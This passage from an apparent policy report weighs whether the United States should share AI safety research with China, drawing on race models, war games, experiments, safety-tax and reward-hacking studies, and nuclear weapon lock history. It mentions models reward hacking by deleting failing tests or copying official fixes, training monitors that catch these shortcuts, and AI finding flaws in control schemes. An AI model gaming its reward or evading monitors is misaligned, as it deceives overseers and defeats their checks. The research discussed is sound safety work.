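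The main results are about knowledge of capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that learning about a rival can make a race either safer or more dangerous. If two states discover that they are far apart, the laggard gives up and the leader can be careful, but if they discover that they are close, both drop their precautions. Public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the paper's main simulation, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes the riskier of the two at a decisiveness of about 6, where a state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

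They illustrate the danger of private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States, thinking it was behind, built missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Their example of the opposite case is Sputnik, a public demonstration that started a race by showing two close competitors how close they were.

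They advise being open early, when nobody knows which research will pay off, and more guarded near the end. It is hard to say which stage AI is in now. The United States and China know a good deal about each other's released models, since CAISI and others publish test results, but much less about unreleased ones. If the race has reached its decisive stage, a published ranking that puts China three months behind could do more harm than a published method for detecting deception, because both sides would learn from the ranking that a small sacrifice of safety might change the result.

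The same paper has a later section on what its introduction calls "safety sharing", and the phrase is easy to misread. It has nothing to do with giving a rival safety methods. It is about whose safety level counts. In the basic model only the winner deploys anything. In the extension the loser also runs risky tests along the way, so the safety of the whole race is a mixture:

*ŝ*₁ = *γ* · *s*₁ + (1 − *γ*) · *s*₂

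This is the overall safety level if the first state wins, and *γ* (gamma) is the share of it that depends on the winner's care. Only the winner's care matters when *γ* is 1, and both states' care matters equally when it is 0.5.

As *γ* falls toward 0.5, the race gets more dangerous. Each state's caution partly benefits its rival but slows only itself, so both choose less safety. In the version where no state knows its own capability, moving *γ* from 1 to 0.5 at an enmity of 0.9 cuts the chosen safety level to 55% of what it was, unless the states were already at the maximum. When states do know their own capability, the danger also rises because the loser is usually the weaker state, and weaker states take fewer precautions.

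This supports the first premise of the argument for sharing, that a rival's accident is everyone's problem. The problem is also worse than the premise suggests, because the leader becomes less careful too. But it doesn't follow that sharing a safety method would solve it. The model doesn't include the case where one state gets a method that lets it be as safe with less loss of speed, and a state that is behind might use such a method to go faster instead of to be safer.

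### How a safety insight can raise the risk

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine that possibility in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The public draft is marked preliminary, so its details may have changed.

In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. Knowledge has three levels, and each period a state has a fixed chance of moving up one. At the third level, a state has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster. Until then, it chooses each period to deploy the most powerful version it can build, a weaker version it understands better, or nothing. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. Both states get a payoff of −1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the loser gets −*e* (enmity again, now between 0 and 1) and the winner gets 0.

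Suppose someone makes the powerful version safer. Each deployment is then less likely to end badly, but a state that would otherwise have waited may decide to deploy it. This is risk compensation, and the same worry comes up about safety devices for nuclear weapons.

In the draft, with enmity at 0.3, the outcome depends on how likely the powerful version is to cause a disaster. If the chance is above about 20%, there is a stable outcome in which neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both deploy only the weaker version if the other catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind still holds back, but both deploy the powerful version if it catches up. Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage.

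The jump can be large. With the draft's other settings, and assuming that the states settle on the safest stable outcome, the race has about a 4% chance of ending in disaster when the powerful version carries a 21% risk. If a safety insight cuts that risk to 15%, the chance of disaster rises to about 16%. Even if the insight cuts the risk to 5%, the lowest value the draft allows, disaster is still slightly more likely than it was with the 21% risk.

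A simpler example, with made-up numbers, shows when this happens. A rival has a 30% chance of deploying a system, which would then have a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The leader shares a method that cuts that 20% to 10%.

| | Chance of deploying | Disaster risk if deployed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the method | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| With it, same behavior | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| With it, break-even | 60% | 10% | 6% |
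| With it, much bolder behavior | 70% | 10% | 7% |

Sharing a method that halves the risk from deployment backfires only if it makes the rival more than twice as likely to deploy. That can't happen if the rival was already more than 50% likely to deploy. If the rival was 30% likely to deploy a system with a 20% risk, the total risk was 6%, so a method that cuts the 20% to below 6% can't backfire even if the rival becomes certain to deploy. Sharing is more of a concern when the improvement is small and the rival was unlikely to deploy without it.

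The table counts disasters but doesn't account for their severity. If the rival also connects its trusted AI to something like a power grid, each accident could be worse, and the break-even point would fall below 60%.

Stafford and colleagues find that risk compensation is less of a problem when enmity is high. Bitter rivals will deploy dangerous systems anyway, so making the systems safer mostly just reduces the risk. Friendlier rivals were holding back, and might deploy once the systems are safer. Higher enmity is still worse overall in this model, since it never lowers the risk and often raises it. But it makes sharing a safety method more useful, while also making the leader less willing to share.

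Their other main result is that a laggard is dangerous when it is behind but still close enough to win. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, and one that has drawn level can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A state in between has a crude system with a fair chance of winning if used at once. If it also hates the thought of losing, it gambles, and the leader may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Helping this laggard catch up can make everyone safer, but the same help might make a weaker one dangerous.

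China is a few months behind on public measures, so it looks more like the capable laggard than the hopeless one. The draft's discussion suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results are good enough to reduce the risk substantially, or work on the safety of less powerful versions of the technology so that states choose those instead. It doesn't recommend a general policy for such a case.

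### Faster safety research or a smaller penalty

A newer model, from Fudenberg and Koh (2026), separates two meanings of "safer". In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, anywhere from stopping completely to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at its own steady rate. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is below the threshold. While it is above the threshold, both firms face a continuous risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The paper suggests that its results for firms may also apply to the United States and China.

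Two firms can either race or pace themselves by advancing together no faster than the safety threshold rises. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both race, and safety research raises the threshold half as fast as the firms could advance. If they start at the threshold, pacing pays better than racing only if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster of at least 5%. If safety research speeds up to 80% of the firms' top speed, they give up less growth by pacing, and the required risk falls to 2%.

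So a shared method that moves the threshold up faster makes restraint easier. A method that leaves the threshold where it is but makes being above it less dangerous makes restraint harder, because it lowers the risk that was holding the firms back. Better emergency shutdown might be an example. Sharing alignment research could do either, depending on the method. Faster safety research also doesn't guarantee restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, if the disaster risk is low enough.

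Models in which players can react to each other also differ from the older models on secrecy. When firms can hide their newest systems for a while, pacing is harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its competitor can respond. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team makes one choice and the race ends, so there is nothing to monitor and no promise to keep. In the newer models, players decide whether to hold back based on what they know the other side has. This seems closer to the situation of two governments that will deal with each other for years.

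### How much weight the numbers can bear

The thresholds in these papers, such as a decisiveness of 6 or a disaster risk of 17%, come from values the modelers chose to make a mechanism visible, not from measurements. Nobody has a precise figure for the enmity between Washington and Beijing. The models can show that an effect is possible and which way it moves when something else changes, but not how often it would happen. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism and tries to estimate its size, using a calibrated model of a period of rapid AI progress. That is a useful direction, although the estimate still depends on the calibration.

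A more serious problem for deciding whether to share is that the basic models assume states know how dangerous their technology is. The models therefore leave out the main reason to share a detector, which is that it could alert a government to a danger it hadn't seen and make it wait. They also treat each state as a single decision-maker that chooses one level of safety, which ignores competition among its own companies.

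### Trading knowledge for restraint

The work above assumes that the leader either gives its knowledge away or keeps it. In *The IAEA Solution*, also a draft marked preliminary, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether the leader could instead trade it for a promise not to race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they don't build weapons.

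In one model, two states accumulate knowledge of basic AI, which brings them steady benefits. At some unknown point, the next discovery will be transformative AI, which benefits the state that gets there first and harms the other. Research is expensive and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Under a bargain between them, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes permanently.

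The leader reaches the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without having to experiment itself. Fewer accidents happen because only one state is experimenting. Whether both sides will accept this arrangement depends on how far ahead the leader is.

- If basic AI brings small benefits, a wide enough gap prevents a race. The draft calls this the Hopeless Laggard effect. A state that is far enough behind either takes the deal or drops out without one.
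- If basic AI is more valuable and the stakes of the breakthrough are high, the gap may have to be neither too small nor too large, which the draft calls the Goldilocks effect. In one worked case, only a gap of exactly two discoveries will do. At one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. At three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to keep paying.
- If basic AI is valuable enough, no gap works, and both states race.

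The bargain can survive imperfect inspection. In the draft, it holds under some settings both when the laggard can do research in secret and when the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered. In the second case, the leader hands over knowledge on a fixed schedule, because the laggard can't otherwise tell when it is due.

Why not just pay the laggard? With money the gap keeps growing, and sooner or later the leader is so far ahead that it can stop paying. The laggard can see this coming and would rather race while it still has a chance. Knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat, and that threat keeps the leader honest. (Money does work in some cases where knowledge does not.)

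Stafford and Trager's model isn't specifically about safety research. They say they don't model investment in safety, although the shared knowledge can include ways to operate a technology safely. They also assume that whatever the leader shares carries no accident risk for the recipient, which is optimistic for an alignment method developed on someone else's models.

Still, it helps in assessing the idea of using a safety method as a bargaining chip. Once China had a single method, it could go back to racing. The bargain needs a supply of discoveries that the laggard wants and can't easily get elsewhere. Safety research probably can't provide that alone, because so much of it is already public, so it would have to be part of a larger package.

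The draft's historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade insisted on access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the superpowers added articles guaranteeing it. The draft also reports less favorable evidence from some studies, which find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of these studies also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons program less likely.

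### War games

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about a race to transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling nearly 200 hours. Most had eight to twelve players, who form four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among projects on a chart of possible technologies. Teams can keep their policy actions or their research choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often with dice, and if a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, a final roll decides whether that AI is safe.

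Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all the games. It often came late and changed who was ahead, particularly when one bloc led in AI research and the other in hacking. Players who had done well for hours lost everything because they hadn't secured their systems. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying.

If theft is that common, withholding safety research protects less than it seems to. It could even leave a rival with a powerful stolen model but without the methods and experience that kept it under control. But the games' rules encourage theft, since "cyber power" is one of the four resources that every team has and secret operations are a standard move. The games show that people who think about AI strategy find theft an obvious thing to try, but they are not evidence of how often it would succeed.

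No team in the war games delayed deploying its most advanced AI over safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players knew the field and personally worried about AI risk. Companies in the games talked to governments about safety and then neglected it in their own research. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, someone usually broke the agreement.

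Taken at face value, this supports the view that unsolved safety problems wouldn't hold a rival back, so sharing safety research would do little to make the rival take more risks. But players gain nothing by waiting on the last turn of a game, and nobody dies if a dice roll goes badly. Real leaders have to live with the consequences, and they answer to generals and colleagues who may want to wait.

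The players were also mostly Europeans and Americans, so when the Chinese government takes safety seriously in the games, as it often does, that reflects what Western players imagine. Gruetzemacher and colleagues are open about such limits. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, and wrote the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and the evidence from the other 26 depends on their memories and some client reports. Role-play like this is good for finding moves that a modeler might not have thought of, but it can't be used to estimate how likely those moves are.

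The facilitators came away thinking that coordination on safety research matters even if some states and companies take more than they contribute. They expect laboratories to differ widely in how much safety research they can use by the end of a race. Some research will be unpublished because it would give away capability insights. Some will be public, but the people who need it won't have noticed it, or won't have the skill or time to adapt it to a system it wasn't made for. If a government withholds its methods until an emergency, a rival may then need months to adapt them.

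### An experiment with a controlled risk

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a later exercise that modelled a race without diplomacy. Its 338 participants played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. Each unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback at the end. The researchers set the maximum chance of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of stopping after each round.

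This comes close to a direct test of risk compensation. If people adjust to danger, they should play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%, but the study detected no such difference. Players in the 10% group chose unsafe development more often, but that difference wasn't statistically significant in the analysis of later rounds. The opponent's behavior mattered more, as the odds that a player would make an unsafe choice nearly doubled when the other player had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although the evidence is weaker and depends on how the analysis is set up. The researchers had not planned either of these last two comparisons.

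The result is mildly encouraging for sharing safety research. A modest safety improvement might change a rival's behavior less than the models predict, while a sense of falling behind might change it more. But a setback in this experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a rival's safety matters because its failure could harm both sides. The players were also individuals choosing between two buttons, with no experts to tell them that the odds had improved.

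Researchers have since given the same game to language models, which could play thousands of races cheaply. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the leading models play more extreme strategies than people and vary less, so they are poor substitutes for human players in this game, let alone for governments.

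## How much alignment research also makes AI more capable

In most of the race models, a safety method changes how dangerous a system is or how much speed its developer gives up for caution, but it doesn't make anyone's AI more capable. The argument for withholding safety methods depends on their also increasing capability, so that sharing them helps a rival catch up. Researchers have measured how some kinds of safety work affect capability, and the results range from large gains to large losses.

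### How human feedback made GPT-3 useful

RLHF, the training method that uses people's ratings of answers, is the standard example of a capability externality. In 2022 OpenAI's alignment team applied it to GPT-3, a model trained only to predict the next word of a text. GPT-3 contained a lot of knowledge but often didn't do what users asked. When a user asked in French for a short story about a time-traveling frog, it produced three more story assignments.

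In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors write good answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used these rankings as the ratings for RLHF, which produced InstructGPT.

Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. In tasks such as summarizing a text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when prompted to be respectful. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computing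 power used to train GPT-3.

The method improved behavior and usefulness together because the raters judged both with a single rating. People dislike answers that are insulting or that ignore the question.

It is less clear how much of this was new capability. RLHF seems mainly to have made existing abilities easier to use. GPT-3 could already do many of the tasks if the user worded the request carefully. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt designed to help it follow instructions, evaluators preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time, down from 85%. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some academic benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation, although the team recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training.

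A rival would have wanted reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that it improved helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in model size did. It also made the model more obedient to harmful instructions, and InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 when a prompt told it to be.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

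In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. They took 26 chat models and combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into one score, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to score as less safe.

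| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers people prefer (two tests) | 62% and 79% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | 20% |
| Avoiding bias (three tests) | −37% to 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that get around safeguards (three tests) | −43% to −28% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
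| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons (three tests) | −88% to −81% |

About half of the benchmarks in the study tracked capability closely. This doesn't show that half of safety research makes AI more capable, because the study compared different models and did not apply a safety method to any of them. Larger models score better at avoiding misconceptions, but a method that improves this score need not make a model better at anything else.

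The correlations are more useful for guessing which safety gains a rival would make without help. If a safety score rises with capability, the rival will probably improve on it just by building stronger models, so withholding a method achieves little. Resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability among 2024 models, so sharing a method for improving it could make more difference.

A newer study shows how much such results depend on the scoring. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, a model reads records of what AI agents did and marks each as safe or unsafe. The benchmark's main score correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that the model marked as safe correlated at only 0.16 with the same test.

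Wang and colleagues also looked for a link between safety scores and success at practical tasks in a simulated shop. They found none after allowing for general knowledge, but with so few models they could have reliably detected only a strong link. An apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety in an early sample of seven models disappeared when the sample grew to 18.

### Training a model to refuse

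To find out what a method does, researchers have to apply it to a model and test the model before and after. *SAVeR²* (2026) puts this as a formula:

Δ = *J*(after) − *J*(before)

*J* is the model's performance on reasoning tasks. If Δ is negative, the loss is called a safety tax.

Safety training can make a model much less capable. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took a model that reasons at length before it answers and trained it on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. When the examples contained almost no reasoning, harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. When the examples contained longer reasoning, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but harmful answers fell only to 30.8%.

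Later methods reduce capability much less. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) reports losses mostly within 1% and never above 2.67%. In *ReSI* (2026), three of four models did as well or better on a set of hard science questions after safety training, while the fourth had a larger loss. These were single runs, so small differences may be due to chance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to a model's training data and finds only a marginal effect on general capability.

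A rival would therefore gain little capability from most refusal training. But *Alignment Pretraining* notes that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method when it does little harm to the model's capabilities, so a rival may skip one that makes its model worse at mathematics. This is awkward for both sides of the secrecy debate, because a rival would be keenest to adopt the methods that also make its models better. Sharing is easiest to defend for methods that have almost no effect on capability, like the newer refusal training.

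### Stopping models from gaming their score

Methods for preventing reward hacking are the best recent evidence that safety work raises capability. A model hacks its reward when it scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure, as when a coding assistant deletes a failing test. Safety researchers see this as a model pursuing the wrong goal, but it also leaves a software company with a product that doesn't work.

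Alibaba's Qwen team measured the effect in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) by training a model to fix bugs in real software, with and without a monitor. Because the bugs came from public projects, the model could sometimes find the official fix and copy it. The monitor checked the commands the model ran, the files it opened and its network use, and lowered the reward when it found such a shortcut. During training, an AI reviewer looked for new tricks and added them to the monitor's list.

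Without the monitor, the model passed the tests with a genuine repair in 40.2% of attempts and with a shortcut in 28.6%, averaged over three benchmarks. With the monitor, the figures were 60.5% and 0.6%, so the rate of genuine repairs rose by half. The team counted a repair as genuine if the monitor hadn't flagged it, so any shortcut the monitor missed would inflate that rate. But the gain is large enough that some of it is probably real.

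*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes similar defenses that Xiaomi built into the training of its own models. An AI agent searched the training tasks for leaked solutions, and engineers closed each leak until the agent found no more. Xiaomi also trained the model on what it calls alignment data, examples in which the model noticed its own cheating and corrected itself. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts. The defenses' effect on capability is unknown because Xiaomi did not train a model without them for comparison, but Xiaomi says they helped keep a very large training run stable.

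Two Chinese developers are already doing this work and publishing it. The Qwen team cites a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI on monitoring, so American openness may have helped, although a citation doesn't show how much. It is probably too late to keep the general idea secret, but a well-tested list of the tricks that the strongest models discover might still be worth guarding.

People disagree about whether research that also makes AI more capable should count as safety research. The forum post *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* argues that many obstacles to alignment are also obstacles to capability, and that models that reward-hack less would be easier to use for other purposes. A commenter on the post describes making automated graders harder to fool as ordinary capability work. The commenter thinks the side effects of safety research are mostly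 small, because companies already push general abilities as hard as they can. The commenter worries more about abilities that nobody trains for, such as finding flaws in the schemes that keep an AI under control.

The commenter's argument is about AI progress as a whole, but a company that is behind can still gain from a method the leading companies already use.

### Inspection tools and tests for dangerous abilities

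Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. An explanation alone doesn't change the model, but developers can act on it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) lists both better performance and improved safety among the results that such work should ideally produce. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes as a reward in training, so that a model learns to make claims that the probes rate as factually correct.

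It is hard to tell how much interpretability has added to general capability. Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of their study because the field had no well-established benchmarks.

Tests for dangerous abilities can help developers make AI more capable, even though testing a model doesn't itself improve it. Examiners want to know the most a model can do, so they look for ways to bring out its best performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and which some developers later built into their models' standing instructions. They also point out that someone who wants to build a dangerous system needs a way to measure progress. An examiner could therefore reasonably keep secret both the test questions and the techniques used to get the best answers.

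A state that is behind in AI may be able to do much of this research itself. The forum post *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* scores safety papers by how much they depended on advances in AI capability. It classifies only 1.9% of the papers from 2025 as dependent on frontier AI, down from 6.5% in 2023. If that is roughly right, researchers using models a few months old could do most of the safety research that gets published. This may not hold for unpublished work inside the leading companies.

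### What experts think rivals can safely work on together

For most safety research, nobody has measured the capability externality, so governments have to rely on judgment. Bucknall and colleagues offered the most systematic version in April 2025. They considered four risks of cooperating with a rival and applied each to four areas of technical work. In outline, their assessment is this:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for sabotage |
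|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely if it only checks a known claim | Unlikely, with the same condition | Possible, especially when inspectors visit data centers | Yes, through a hidden flaw that lets a rival fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely, since they set down existing knowledge | Minimal where both sides know the subject | Avoidable by leaving out security topics | Little, though states may bend standards to their own interests |
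| Infrastructure | Possible, since the same tools serve other research | Possible, but hard to hide on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Yes, through misuse of shared computers or hidden flaws |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly, but a hard test can become a target | Possible through techniques that bring out a model's best performance | Depends on the subject, and high for cyberattacks | Low for shared questions, higher for joint tests on real models |

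They rate verification as easier to share because the parties can limit it to claims they have already made to each other. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries photograph each other's territory from aircraft, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI agreement could similarly let an inspector confirm how much computing power a training run used without learning how the training worked.

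Protocols are written procedures, such as a shared way to report accidents. Neither side has to reveal a new discovery to write one, so the main danger is political, because governments and companies use international standards to favor their own industries.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because computers bought for safety experiments can also train dangerous models. Joint evaluations may require each side to give the other access to its models and testing systems. Bucknall and colleagues still think parts of both areas, such as general testing software and tests for false or biased answers, are suitable for cooperation.

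All of this is expert judgment. The paper has 22 authors, who argue from examples and historical parallels. They ran no experiments and did not try to weigh the risks against the benefits. They also did not assess alignment training or interpretability separately, although much of the disagreement about capability is over those two areas.

At least one of their judgments now looks less secure. They thought cooperating on ways to evaluate monitoring systems would not carry the same risk of advancing a rival's capabilities as cooperating on evaluations of the models themselves. The Qwen team has since used a monitor to train a model that programs much better, so a test that helps a rival build better monitors might also help it build better models.

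### A system that scores the same but is ready to use

A safety method can also make a system more suitable for deployment without raising its benchmark scores. In the Qwen experiment, the model passed 68.8% of the tests without the monitor and 61.1% with it, counting both honest and dishonest passes. Someone who saw only those totals would think the monitor had made the model worse.

*SpecBench* (2026) finds a similar gap between scores and working software. It gives AI agents a description of a program and a set of visible tests, then runs hidden tests that combine the same features as a real user would. All the leading agents scored near the maximum on the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length.

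This matters more to a military buyer than to most others. Suppose an AI that controls a drone goes beyond its orders in 1% of its decisions, and a safety method cuts this to 0.1%. A benchmark of single decisions would rise from 99% to 99.9%, which looks trivial. But if a mission takes 50 decisions and the errors are independent, the chance of completing it without such an error rises from about 61% to 95%. A commander might reject the first system and buy the second. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any long task.)

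Sharing alignment methods carries the most strategic risk when the methods make a model follow orders reliably over long tasks. An army would also value methods that make a model resist hijacking, since an enemy would try to hijack it. The army would have less use for training that makes a model refuse to discuss weapons, and might well remove that training.

### What a test of the premise would need

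A convincing test would train one copy of a model with the safety method and give a second copy the same amount of ordinary training, since extra training alone might explain a gain. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes a similar comparison. Adding training on a written constitution (a set of principles for the model's behavior) to a run that rewarded cheating raised coding scores from 66% to 82% in one setting and from 49% to 57% in another. Adding ordinary chat data did not raise them.

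The researchers would also have to repeat the runs, use models of several sizes, and measure safety and usefulness on the same models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that existing studies measure different aspects of the safety tax and calls for measuring safety, users' preferences and performance together. The usefulness tests should include long tasks, hidden tests and a count of rare failures, because short benchmarks don't test much of what makes a system ready to deploy.

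To make the result relevant to secrecy, the second copy of the model should use the best public safety method, since the rival already has it. A separate team should also try to reproduce the gain using only the published paper. If it can't, much of the value is tacit knowledge, and publishing the paper helps the rival less than it seems to.

A government could then express the gain as time. If the rival's models improve by ten points a year on some test and the published method adds two points, sharing it gives the rival about ten weeks of progress. The government could weigh that against the expected reduction in accidents. Doing the same for military use would be harder, because armies rarely publish how reliable a system must be before they deploy it.

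## Nuclear weapon locks that the United States shared or withheld

American officials have had to decide before whether to share a safety technology with other countries, in the case of nuclear weapons. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone without the code from using a nuclear weapon. Between 1961 and 2007 the United States shared this kind of technology with the Soviet Union and later with Russia but refused it to China and Pakistan, although it had much the same reason to want all these countries' weapons kept safe from thieves and rogue officers.

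In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses archives and 20 interviews to compare the four decisions. He concludes that sharing depended on more than Washington's willingness. An American could explain a simple lock in a speech, but sharing complicated ones also required trust and the tacit knowledge that comes from working together.

### From a coded switch to a lock inside the warhead

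The United States developed the lock, called a permissive action link (PAL), mainly because of its allies. It kept nuclear weapons in several European countries, and Congress wanted firmer American control over them. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) also lists enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops among those a PAL has to stop. American officers resented the suggestion that they couldn't be trusted, and worried that a lock might fail when they needed the weapon. In June 1962, President Kennedy nonetheless ordered PALs for the weapons in Europe.

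The early PAL was an electromechanical switch with a four-digit code, and some weapons had only a combination lock. Without the code, nobody could arm the weapon in the normal way. But a four-digit code has only 10,000 combinations, so a thief trying one every ten seconds could try them all in about 28 hours. A skilled person could also bypass the early locks, though with difficulty.

Later PALs have codes of six or twelve digits and permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. They accept different codes for different jobs, such as arming one group of weapons, disarming them or testing the lock. The newest contain a microprocessor. Bellovin, a computer security researcher who worked from public documents without a security clearance, thinks they interrupt the high-voltage path to the detonators, inside a tamper-resistant skin. The warhead also has sensors that check whether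 it is moving as it would in a real attack, such as accelerating on a missile and then falling freely.

An engineer could explain the early kind of lock to a foreign colleague mostly by saying "put a coded switch in the arming circuit." The economist Thomas Schelling said that a 12-year-old who had the concept could understand the mechanics within minutes. To help a foreign colleague build the later kind, an engineer needs to know how that country's warhead fires, which electrical path every detonation depends on, and where an intruder might cut in. Weapons laboratories are especially reluctant to discuss these details with a rival.

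Even the United States was slow to adopt the locks it invented. In 1974 it still had unlocked nuclear weapons in Greece or Turkey. In 1981 half of its PALs were still mechanical combination locks, and its submarine missiles got a comparable control only by 1997. Bellovin adds that the launch code for its land-based strategic missiles was once 00000000, although the Air Force has denied using that code to enable a missile. If the United States took 35 years, a rival that hasn't adopted a shared safety method after two or three years may still do so.

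### The four decisions

| Recipient | Years | Technology in question | Earlier joint work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic idea of a coded lock | Little | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex locks | Visits and talks, mostly on other subjects | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex locks | Little | Withheld, but simpler aid went ahead |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex safety and security methods | Years of it | Shared |

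The Soviet Union learned the basic concepts behind the locks from a public speech, a meeting in Chicago, and the Pugwash conference, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met unofficially. With these concepts, Soviet engineers could build their own locks without letting an American near a Soviet warhead.

China repeatedly asked the United States to share its nuclear weapon locks in the 1990s. The Clinton administration refused because it thought explaining them would reveal too much about American warhead designs. But the two countries' laboratories worked together on guarding and counting nuclear material, using equipment that could be installed without knowing how a warhead works. In 1998 they set up a model storage site at an institute in Beijing, with American cameras, metal detectors, coded locks and a barcode system for the material. The exchanges ended in 1999 after the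 Cox report, in which a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China of stealing nuclear secrets.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and American officials worried that terrorists might get hold of one. They considered offering PALs but decided they could not legally do so. Instead, from 2001 the United States spent about $100 million on a secret program that provided helicopters, night-vision equipment, radiation detectors and training for Pakistani guards. American officials later came to believe that Pakistan had developed its own lock.

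The United States went further with Russia. An agreement of December 1994 let scientists from both countries' weapons laboratories work together on the safety and security of warheads. One result was TOBOS, an automated system that tracks the location and condition of Russian warheads. TOBOS connects to the warheads, so the engineers had to deal with the kind of detail that the United States would not discuss with China.

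The Americans found a way to help without revealing their own designs. A Russian engineer would describe an approach, and an American who knew that it would not work would say so, without explaining what the United States had done instead. American scientists had used the same method with France in the early 1970s and called it negative guidance. It works only if the listener is already skilled enough to benefit from learning that an approach fails.

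The two sides also built a device for checking each other's claims. It measured the radiation from a closed container and gave a yes-or-no result for a fixed test, such as whether the plutonium inside was weapons-grade. The raw measurements, which would have revealed the plutonium's age, mass and composition, stayed inside the machine. The scientists demonstrated it at the Los Alamos laboratory in 2000, but no treaty used it.

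### What people feared from sharing

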